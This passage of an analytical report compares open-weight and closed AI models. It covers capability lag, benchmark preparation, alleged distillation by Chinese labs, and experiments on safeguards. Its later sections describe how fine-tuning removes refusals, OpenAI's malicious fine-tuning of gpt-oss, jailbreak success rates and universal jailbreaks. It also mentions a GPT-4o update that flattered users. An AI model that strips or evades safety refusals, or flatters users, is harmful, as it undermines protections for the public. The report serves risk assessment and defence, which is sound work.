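The argument for independence became more concrete in June 2026, when a US government decision suspended access to Anthropic's most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Digitalic. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that developers and executives had told her they were "burned" after building apps on Claude Fable 5 and losing access shortly after its release. She didn't name them or say what losses the interruption caused. Some may have been able to switch to an older Claude model or to OpenAI, so a second closed supplier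 would have been another remedy besides open-weight models.

A developer can't switch off a model that runs on a company's own servers, but a government could still forbid the company to use it, as the White House had considered doing with Chinese models. Palazzolo's claim that it is hard for the government to stop companies from using open models unless they do business with the government is therefore easier to defend than Digitalic's broader conclusion that nobody can switch off such a model.

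Changing models can be quick. Alderson reports in *GLM 5.2 and the coming AI margin collapse (part 1)* that he switched Claude Code to GLM 5.2 by changing the web address, key and model name. In text-only work, he could hardly tell the difference, apart from the slower speed. At a large company, developers' habits may be the obstacle to adopting open-weight models. Wendell, Bhatia and colleagues warn in *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale* that developers used to one harness may be so reluctant to leave it that they are effectively tied to the models it works best with.

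### What researchers can do with the weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can read its internal numbers, change some of them and observe the effect, or continue training from a known starting point. Others can later repeat the experiment on exactly the same model, which may be impossible with a closed model that its developer has updated or retired.

Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that when Cursor continued training Kimi K2.5, the better the model became at predicting text, the better it performed after reinforcement learning. This is useful because reinforcement learning on long programming tasks is expensive, and a team can measure prediction before paying for it. Cursor could study this link only because it had weights it could keep training. Other laboratories can start from the same weights and look for the same relationship, but they can't repeat the experiment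 exactly because Cursor hasn't published all its training data.

imec's comparison is easier to repeat. The 64 tasks come from a public benchmark, and anyone with the hardware can download the same versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM. The results for Opus 4.8 can be checked only for as long as Anthropic offers it.

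## How far open models trail closed ones

Builders who switched to an open model usually accepted somewhat weaker capabilities. Analysts often express this gap as a capability lag, the time open models take to match closed ones. Estimates published in 2025 ranged from about three months to a year, and those from 2026 mostly range from three to eight months. Much of the disagreement comes from analysts using different tests and different criteria for when an open model has caught up.

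### Counting back from a score

The calculation is a subtraction:

capability lag = date an open-weight model reaches a score − date a closed model first reached it

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Raschka looked up its score on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and found 337. The first publicly available closed model to score that high, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had come out 64 days earlier, on September 1.

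The lag then grew by a day every day, because no better open model appeared. By December 3 it was 93 days, and Anthropic had meanwhile released Fable 5.2, which scored 368. Measuring the lag on the day an open model is released captures it at its smallest. On that measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026 and Amazon's Ergo 175 days in December.

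A lag in days also doesn't show a buyer how much better the best closed model is. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with a score of 51 on Artificial Analysis' main index, had matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. If Anthropic had released a model the next day that scored 90, GLM-5.2's lag behind GPT-5.4 would still have been 3.4 months.

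The measured gap can even depend on which model one starts from. On the index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the closed model GPT-5 scored 150.0 when it came out on August 7, 2025. The open model Kimi K2.6 passed it with 151.6 on April 20, 2026, more than eight months later. But if one starts from K2.6 and looks back for a closed model at its level, the match is Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out only five months earlier. Scores rise in jumps, so the two methods rarely give the same gap.

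### What analysts estimated in 2025

Menlo Ventures put the lag at nine to twelve months, the most pessimistic estimate that year, but gave no method. Epoch AI found an average lag of 3.5 months and published its method. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Chinese open models on its own computers and published their scores, but did not publish a lag in months.

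| Source | What it compared | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, July 2025 | Open and closed models in general | None given | 9 to 12 months |
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models | 19 benchmarks, some of them private | DeepSeek behind on almost all |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The best open and closed models since January 2023 | One index combining many benchmarks | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
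| CAISI, December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and others | Eight benchmarks | Close on short questions, behind on agent tasks |

Epoch AI counted an open model as caught up once its score was statistically tied with the closed model's. By that standard, DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months. The gap also varied widely around the average. Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for a few weeks in 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

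Epoch AI's scores don't support Menlo's figure. In the week Menlo published it, the best open model on Epoch's index was probably Alibaba's new Qwen3-235B, at 145.8. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April, 100 days earlier. Menlo may have been thinking of how well models did inside real products, which an index of benchmarks captures poorly, but nobody can check this because Menlo gave no method.

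CAISI's scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, give a rough measure of the lag, which varied by task. The model got 93.1% on problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, slightly more than GPT-5, which was then three months old. On SWE-Bench Verified, where a model has to fix reported faults in real programs, it got 56.2%, while Opus 4 got 66.7%. Opus 4 was already five and a half months old, so the lag on that test was longer than that.

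### Two, four, six or eight months

The estimates for spring 2026 differ even more. DeepSeek's own technical report showed that its V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for January to May, or six under a stricter rule.

CAISI used a method from school examinations, in which each model has an ability and each task a difficulty:

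chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and scales them so that each 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 14 times for every failure.

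Open models probably trail closed ones by closer to six months than four. Epoch AI's four-month estimate depends on a generous definition of catching up. It recalculated its index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Under a stricter rule, the open model's best estimate had to be higher, and the lag was six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other.

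CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), gave a similar result. It found that GLM-5.2, released on June 16, matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of about six months. That is longer than the 3.4 months yaroslavvb had estimated for the same model.

The most recent figures for the lag don't agree either. Raschka's figure, 93 days on December 3, is the shortest. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity. In September, it had listed a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag there represents a lot of progress.

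When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index in late October, the gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points under the old version to 12 under the new one, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). The 12-point gap counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, with a score of 46, although its weights weren't out yet. The best models available to download that day, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. A month later, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and K3.1 Pro 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

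### Tests that developers can prepare for

A developer that knows a benchmark's questions can train its model on similar ones, or on the questions themselves if they have leaked into its data. The score then rises faster than the model's general ability. CAISI's results for four tests suggest how large this effect may be.

| Test | Kind of task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
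| GPQA Diamond (public) | Multiple-choice science questions | 91.4% | 90.4% | 95.5% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (public) | School competition mathematics | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Fixing faults in programs | 75.3% | 73.6% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 43.8% | 78.0% |

All the models get nearly everything right on the mathematics test, so it no longer separates them. The last two rows are more useful to compare. Both tests involve software work that a model does as an agent over many steps, but only SWE-Bench Verified is public. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench. The tasks also differ, so preparation for the public test may not fully explain why the gap is wider on PortBench. Still, Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, whereas CAISI found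 it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI has a stake in the results. It is under orders to compare American AI with that of adversaries, and the Commerce Secretary announced its first DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". But CAISI says it settled on its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA to check that it was running the model properly.

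*How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. It found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. The gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1. Closed developers also train towards public tests, so the difference suggests only that open developers do it more or gain more from it.

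This probably also explains part of the change in Artificial Analysis' index, since private questions or hidden answers make up 60% of the new version's weight. But the new version also gives more weight to long practical tasks, and ITHome's account doesn't separate the two effects.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to its era, so a single set can't measure all of the models since 2023. Early models score near zero on a test hard enough for today's models, so their order is mostly noise. A test made for the early models is now as uninformative as the mathematics row above.

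### Short questions and long jobs

Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. Suppose a closed model gets each step right 99% of the time and an open model 97%, and neither can recover from a mistake. They look almost equal on a single question, but on a 50-step task the closed model finishes about 61% of the time and the open one about 22%.

Real agents can often correct themselves, so the effect is usually weaker than this, but it still appears in measurements. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute put open models about four months behind on separate cybersecurity tasks and about seven months behind in a simulated 32-step attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026). The institute treated the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests.

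Open models sometimes beat closed ones on long tasks. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. On FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a program's maintainers would accept a model's changes to it, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%. But on a hard set of expert questions, K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%. A company whose work resembles one of these tests would learn more from the results of that test than from any average.

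### What the same money buys

Most estimates of the lag compare models at their strongest, regardless of price. A customer with a fixed budget may face a much smaller gap. According to ITHome, Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task at its highest setting and $0.98 at its lowest, and it scored 23 points less at the lowest setting. That puts its score there at about 35, only 3 points above the best downloadable models of the day. However, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was among the ten highest-scoring models at $0.96 per task, so a customer with a dollar to spend per task had other closed options.

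Open models sometimes cost more than closed models of similar quality. In September 2025 CAISI found an American model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's best for 35% less. By spring 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, with differences ranging from 53% less to 41% more. Kimi K3, a later open model, had a much smaller price advantage. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that it cost $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.04 for V4 Pro.

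### Models that outsiders can't use

Closed developers sometimes have better models than the ones they sell. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations. Epoch AI leaves out models that lack enough public scores, and Raschka counts only publicly available models, so both warn that the true lag may be longer. This doesn't matter to someone choosing among the models on sale, but it does to a government that wants to know how long after a laboratory first builds a dangerous ability the public will be able to download a model that has it.

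Given all these choices, extending a trend line is risky. In June 2026, Dborin (2026) drew a line through the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis' main index and found that it reached zero on December 3, hence the partly joking title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka's count of the lag on the Progress Index was 93 days.

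### The dispute over distillation

Closed developers say open models stay this close by training on closed models' answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers. It said they had collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating its terms of service and its ban on use from China.

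Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the alleged exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. MiniMax and Moonshot targeted programming and tool use, while DeepSeek targeted written reasoning. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total, so Claude's answers are an unlikely source of most of what its models can do. The small share doesn't clear DeepSeek, however, because fine-tuning on a few well-chosen examples can change a model a good deal.

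Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, so Lichtenberg (2026) said the quarrel was about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The false accounts are the stronger part of Anthropic's complaint, because opening thousands of accounts under false pretences to distill a competitor's model goes beyond the ordinary practice of distilling one's own. Sympathy for the complaint was limited, and Artzi noted some glee, "not misplaced", at AI laboratories protesting about stolen intellectual property.

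Even if the companies broke the rules, doing so may not explain their progress, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny that it does. Artzi reported that some people doubted the more recent accusations because of the timeline and questions about how well distillation works, while others had found evidence for them. The timeline is tight for Kimi K3, which American officials accused Moonshot of distilling from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 became available on June 9, and Moonshot unveiled K3 less than six weeks later. That is enough time to fine-tune a nearly finished model on Fable's answers, but hardly enough to build one from them.

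K3's uneven abilities may also point to distillation. It did well on general tests but much worse than the leading American models at developing cyberattacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might be the reason. Training towards popular benchmarks could produce the same pattern. K3.1 Pro's first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is evidence against distillation, since a model that only copied others would be unlikely to beat all of them. But a laboratory can also distil a model first and then improve it by reinforcement learning.

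If the accusation is right, and distillation accounts for much of open models' progress, the lag depends partly on what closed developers allow. They can hide their models' reasoning, as most now do, and block suspicious accounts. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and DeepSeek is reportedly dealing with the effects. Tom's Hardware estimated that the lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. Open models would also have trouble overtaking closed ones in general, and they could learn nothing from a model its developer had not released.

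If Chinese laboratories did not rely on distillation, or if it only saved them some time, better defences against it would change little. The lag would depend on their researchers, data and access to chips, and American companies that expect a lasting lead would be overestimating their advantage. The next year may not show how much distillation matters, because the United States has also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it lacked chips. If open models fall further behind in 2027, the chip shortage and the defences against distillation will both be plausible explanations. The evidence so far fits the view that distillation helped some laboratories with some skills, but nobody outside them can say how many months it saved.

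### What a few months are worth

For builders, a shorter lag means a shorter wait before they can use a new ability in a model they control. But the lag alone is a poor measure of usefulness. It shrank only modestly, from 130 days for DeepSeek R1 at release to 95 for Kimi K3. Yet Cloutier and colleagues wrote that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely too strong, while K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding jobs that had made Anthropic rich. Closed models had become much more capable in the meantime, and open ones had followed almost as far behind.

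The lag also matters to people worried about misuse. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that closed models have been about six months ahead for several years and probably will be in future, which gives society that long to notice a danger and prepare before anyone can download a model that poses it. The estimate for past years roughly matches the stricter measurements. The forecast is less well supported, because the British institute found that the lag in cybersecurity had fallen from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026.

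Dangerous abilities also take longer to reach home computers than rented servers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models from up to a year earlier. Until these smaller models catch up, anyone who wants to misuse the strongest open model has to rent or buy more powerful hardware, which costs money and may leave a trail. The same delay affects a doctor who wants to run a model on a laptop so that patients' records stay there.

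The months by which open models trail closed ones help only if defenders use them. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and the trusted organisations that received it found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after the announcement, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight model had similarly strong abilities. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, the lag would have been just as long, but attackers could have started using the model on the same day as defenders.

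## Experiments on removing and hardening safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so someone who wants to misuse a capable model must get past those refusals after obtaining it. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested how much protection remains once the weights are public, and whether developers could build in safeguards that last. Ordinary refusals held up poorly. Leaving hazardous text out of the training data worked much better, at least for biology and in small models.

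### Refusals come off and filters stay behind

The filters on a closed service don't come with the weights. A developer can publish the filters separately, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but fine-tuning can remove them. Researchers have designed safeguards to resist such fine-tuning, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer, each a small adjustment of the weights, have consistently undone them. Removing refusals takes little expertise or money, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, and Hugging Face already hosts thousands of model copies with the refusals removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski,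 Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes current safeguards on open models as trivial to subvert.

Users can also weaken a safeguard by accident. In earlier experiments, fine-tuning on harmless text sometimes weakened safeguards, so an insurer like Alder Mutual could end up with a less cautious model after training it only on customer letters.

Closed models have weaknesses too. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 and discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that get past a model's refusals on a wide range of subjects. But xAI and Google can patch their models. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous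 version. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month by the time Casper and colleagues wrote.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Developers of earlier open models had estimated the danger by counting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that this tests the wrong version, because a determined attacker would alter the model first. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore made the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b it could and tested that.

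The researchers imagined an attacker with skilled engineers, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods and didn't release the results.

They first trained the model to stop refusing requests. The altered model refused almost nothing and kept its scores on general science questions. They then trained one version further on biology and web research, and another on breaking into computer systems. For comparison, they tested three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its internal rules at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

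One of the biology tests shows why refusal rates can mislead. It consists of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. But the altered version scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though Wallace and colleagues had given it extra training on that skill.

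The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and trailed it on the other three. It was generally the strongest open model, but seldom by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on one set of procedures, and clearly ahead of all three other open models only on a new troubleshooting test. The nonprofit SecureBio helped run four more tests, on which the altered model roughly matched o3 on average and beat DeepSeek by about three to five points.

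Training gpt-oss for cyberattacks achieved very little. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. When they tested it on professional-level challenges, its improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. In simulated networks, where an attack takes a chain of steps, no model they tested completed any exercise without hints.

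gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gave it nothing new. Most of its failures came from poor general work habits: it wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches. More practice at hacking didn't cure these faults. That was reassuring about gpt-oss but less so about its successors, since builders wanted better agents and developers were working hard to supply them.

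OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues therefore judged that the release might add a small amount of biological capability and that the added risk was small.

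OpenAI's comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added beyond existing open models, because OpenAI didn't give rivals such as DeepSeek and Kimi the same malicious fine-tuning, which might have raised their scores. The absolute scores are less certain. OpenAI used small training sets and simple tools, so a patient attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

The same results look less reassuring in absolute terms. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the best models, open and closed, came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on the test of practical biological knowledge. gpt-oss added little partly because so much capability was already available.

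### A baseline that rises with every release

Bengio and colleagues warned that small increases in risk can add up. Suppose developers may release any model that scores up to three points above the best open model on a test of dangerous ability. Ten successive releases could then raise the best open model's score by 30 points, even though each release followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem and advised developers to consider the absolute risk as well as the increase.

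By late 2026 developers were comparing their models with a much higher baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a model its lowest cyber rating, "Limited", if it neither materially shifts the advantage towards attackers nor materially expands threats relative to comparable open-weight models. The testers placed Beam about level with such models and described it as a capable assistant that couldn't carry out a difficult intrusion alone. In August 2025 the open model OpenAI had trained for hacking couldn't finish one simulated network exercise. By November 2026 Z.ai's open GLM-5.3 had completed several multi-stage attacks in another laboratory's simulations. The tests differ, but a model that would have stood out in 2025 could be considered ordinary by late 2026.

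Comparing a new model's risks with those of existing models still makes sense, because withholding a model that adds no risk protects nobody. But there also needs to be a fixed upper limit on risk, and somebody has to enforce it.

At present, the developer decides whether to release a model's weights. OpenAI's own group cleared gpt-oss, and although SecureBio and the evaluator METR gave feedback, neither could have stopped the release. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai warned in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Z.ai set the length of the delay itself. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of release, in which rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety determine how open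 a model may be. Governments have acknowledged that restricting a release is among the strongest safeguards available, but Zhang found no clear procedure for deciding when to do it.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A model that refuses to explain something may still contain the information, which is why a little more training can bring the answer out. O'Brien and colleagues, a group that included the nonprofit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tried to build models that had never learned such information. They worked on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents.

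They designed a filter with two stages. A program first checked each document for words from a list that another language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these words to need further review. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then checked the rest to separate hazardous texts from those that merely used the same vocabulary. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

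For the main part of pretraining, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had caught, 8.4% of the total. They preferred losing harmless biology text to missing harmful material. For one model, they used the classifier in the last phase of training, which reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5%.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, on the same number of tokens. They measured the effect with a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics close to dangerous biology but with fairly harmless answers. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so they discarded the ones that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also tested the models without showing them the options together. In that harder form, the filtered models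 did no better than chance.

The researchers then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of hazardous subjects.

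Ten thousand steps is a small attack in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that running it for longer would cost an attacker very little. They expect good data to be the greater obstacle. The creators of the question set and its accompanying documents reported spending more than $200,000, and that material is only a mild substitute for truly dangerous data. Someone with the expertise to assemble such data would also need the model less.

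The filtered models lost no measurable ability on questions covering 53 subjects outside biology, or on tests of common sense and reading. This is good evidence that the filter didn't do broad damage, but the tests covered unrelated subjects, and a virologist would presumably find a model that had read so little virology less useful. The models were also weaker than other open models of their size and weren't trained as chatbots, so the experiment can't show how much filtering would weaken a leading model.

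The filter doesn't help when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract with the answer. This weakness matters more now that agents routinely search the web. In OpenAI's experiment, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing, and filtering doesn't prevent browsing.

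O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right passage could simply read it. That answer is fair for one abstract, but less convincing if an agent can find and combine hundreds of papers that a novice couldn't follow. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the supplied passages, but no defence they tried worked against supplied passages combined with fine-tuning.

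They also tried teaching the models false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspected the false documents had made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. After they removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini.

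Removing half of a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing all of it, because a fact that appears in 100 documents may still appear in 50. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work but that its success may depend heavily on the details, which developers seldom publish. They list other studies in which filtering reduced knowledge of whole scientific fields, and one in which it failed on narrower scientific topics. One of the successful studies used models of at most 500 million parameters. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment near that size. Larger models can learn more from each example, so they may need a stricter filter.

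Filtering has also done little to prevent toxic language or a general willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on filtered text and found these models weren't consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering's effect depends on how much precise knowledge a behaviour requires. A model needs no particular facts to be abusive, but to help with a difficult laboratory procedure it needs many exact details, which appear in a small share of documents.

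Cybersecurity poses another difficulty because repairing a security flaw and exploiting it require much of the same knowledge, most of which comes from ordinary text about software. Casper and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a filter can separate offensive hacking from defence. A filter broad enough to make a model bad at hacking would probably also make it bad at programming, which is one of the main things companies pay for. OpenAI's results fit this explanation, since gpt-oss lacked general competence more than facts about hacking.

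Still, skill at programming doesn't always make a model good at attacks. Anthropic tested whether models could take full control of a program, and GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time, close to the 6% of Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which are also good at programming, scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Developers may therefore have some control over this ability through what they choose to train, even if they can't filter it out.

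### What GLM and other open models refused

In 2026 the nonprofit SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2, Z.ai's model before GLM-5.3. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and that it refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. The cyber comparison with Opus must therefore rest on incomplete results or other evidence.

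Other evaluators also found GLM-5.2 capable at cyber tasks. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of four months for GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks and about five months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release.

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages, and the model completed three of them at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. No other open model had done as well in Irregular's tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test. GLM-5.3 didn't refuse any of the offensive tasks.

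Anthropic got a different result on refusals. When its researchers used GLM-5.3 as Z.ai had released it, the model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models did, Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic and Irregular probably tested different kinds of request, which would explain why the model never refused Irregular's. After Anthropic's researchers removed the model's safeguards, it refused only 6% of the time. Even without changing the weights, they got past the safeguards 64% of the time with one simple technique and 92% of the time with another. Fasano and colleagues reported that their attacks didn't succeed against Claude models with safeguards in place.

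Anthropic sells a competing product and benefits when releasing open models looks reckless. But Irregular and SaferAI also reported poor safeguards in Z.ai's models, and Anthropic's main result on GLM-5.3's ability makes its own lead look small. In a test of building working attacks on Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

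When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique on DeepSeek R1-0528 in 2025, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) found that all three open models did worse than Claude Opus 4.8 on safety tests. Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the study from the AI-security company Superagent. Nemotron is made by Nvidia, an American company, so weak safeguards aren't limited to Chinese models.

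An open model's refusal rate hardly matters for a skilled attacker, who can remove the refusals or download a copy without them. It matters more for people who would give up after a refusal or wouldn't know where to find such a copy. It may also affect the many customers who use an open model through an inference provider, which can add its own filters but doesn't have to.

### From a test score to an attack

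These experiments all measured how well models scored on tasks that researchers chose to represent parts of an attack. None measured harm to anyone, and several other things would have to go right before a high score led to a real attack.

Most of the biology tests are written questions. A model that answers them as well as an expert may be able to advise a novice, but the novice still has to obtain materials and work with them by hand. Researchers can measure a model's practical help more directly with an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss consisted of automated tests, so it didn't measure how much the model would help a person.

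Cybersecurity tests come closer to the real activity because the model breaks into an actual program, although in a sealed environment. Wallace and colleagues say their simulated networks were simpler than a real company's. A model that needs hundreds of attempts could still be useful to someone searching published code for flaws, where failures cost only money, but on a live network that many failures would probably alert its defenders.

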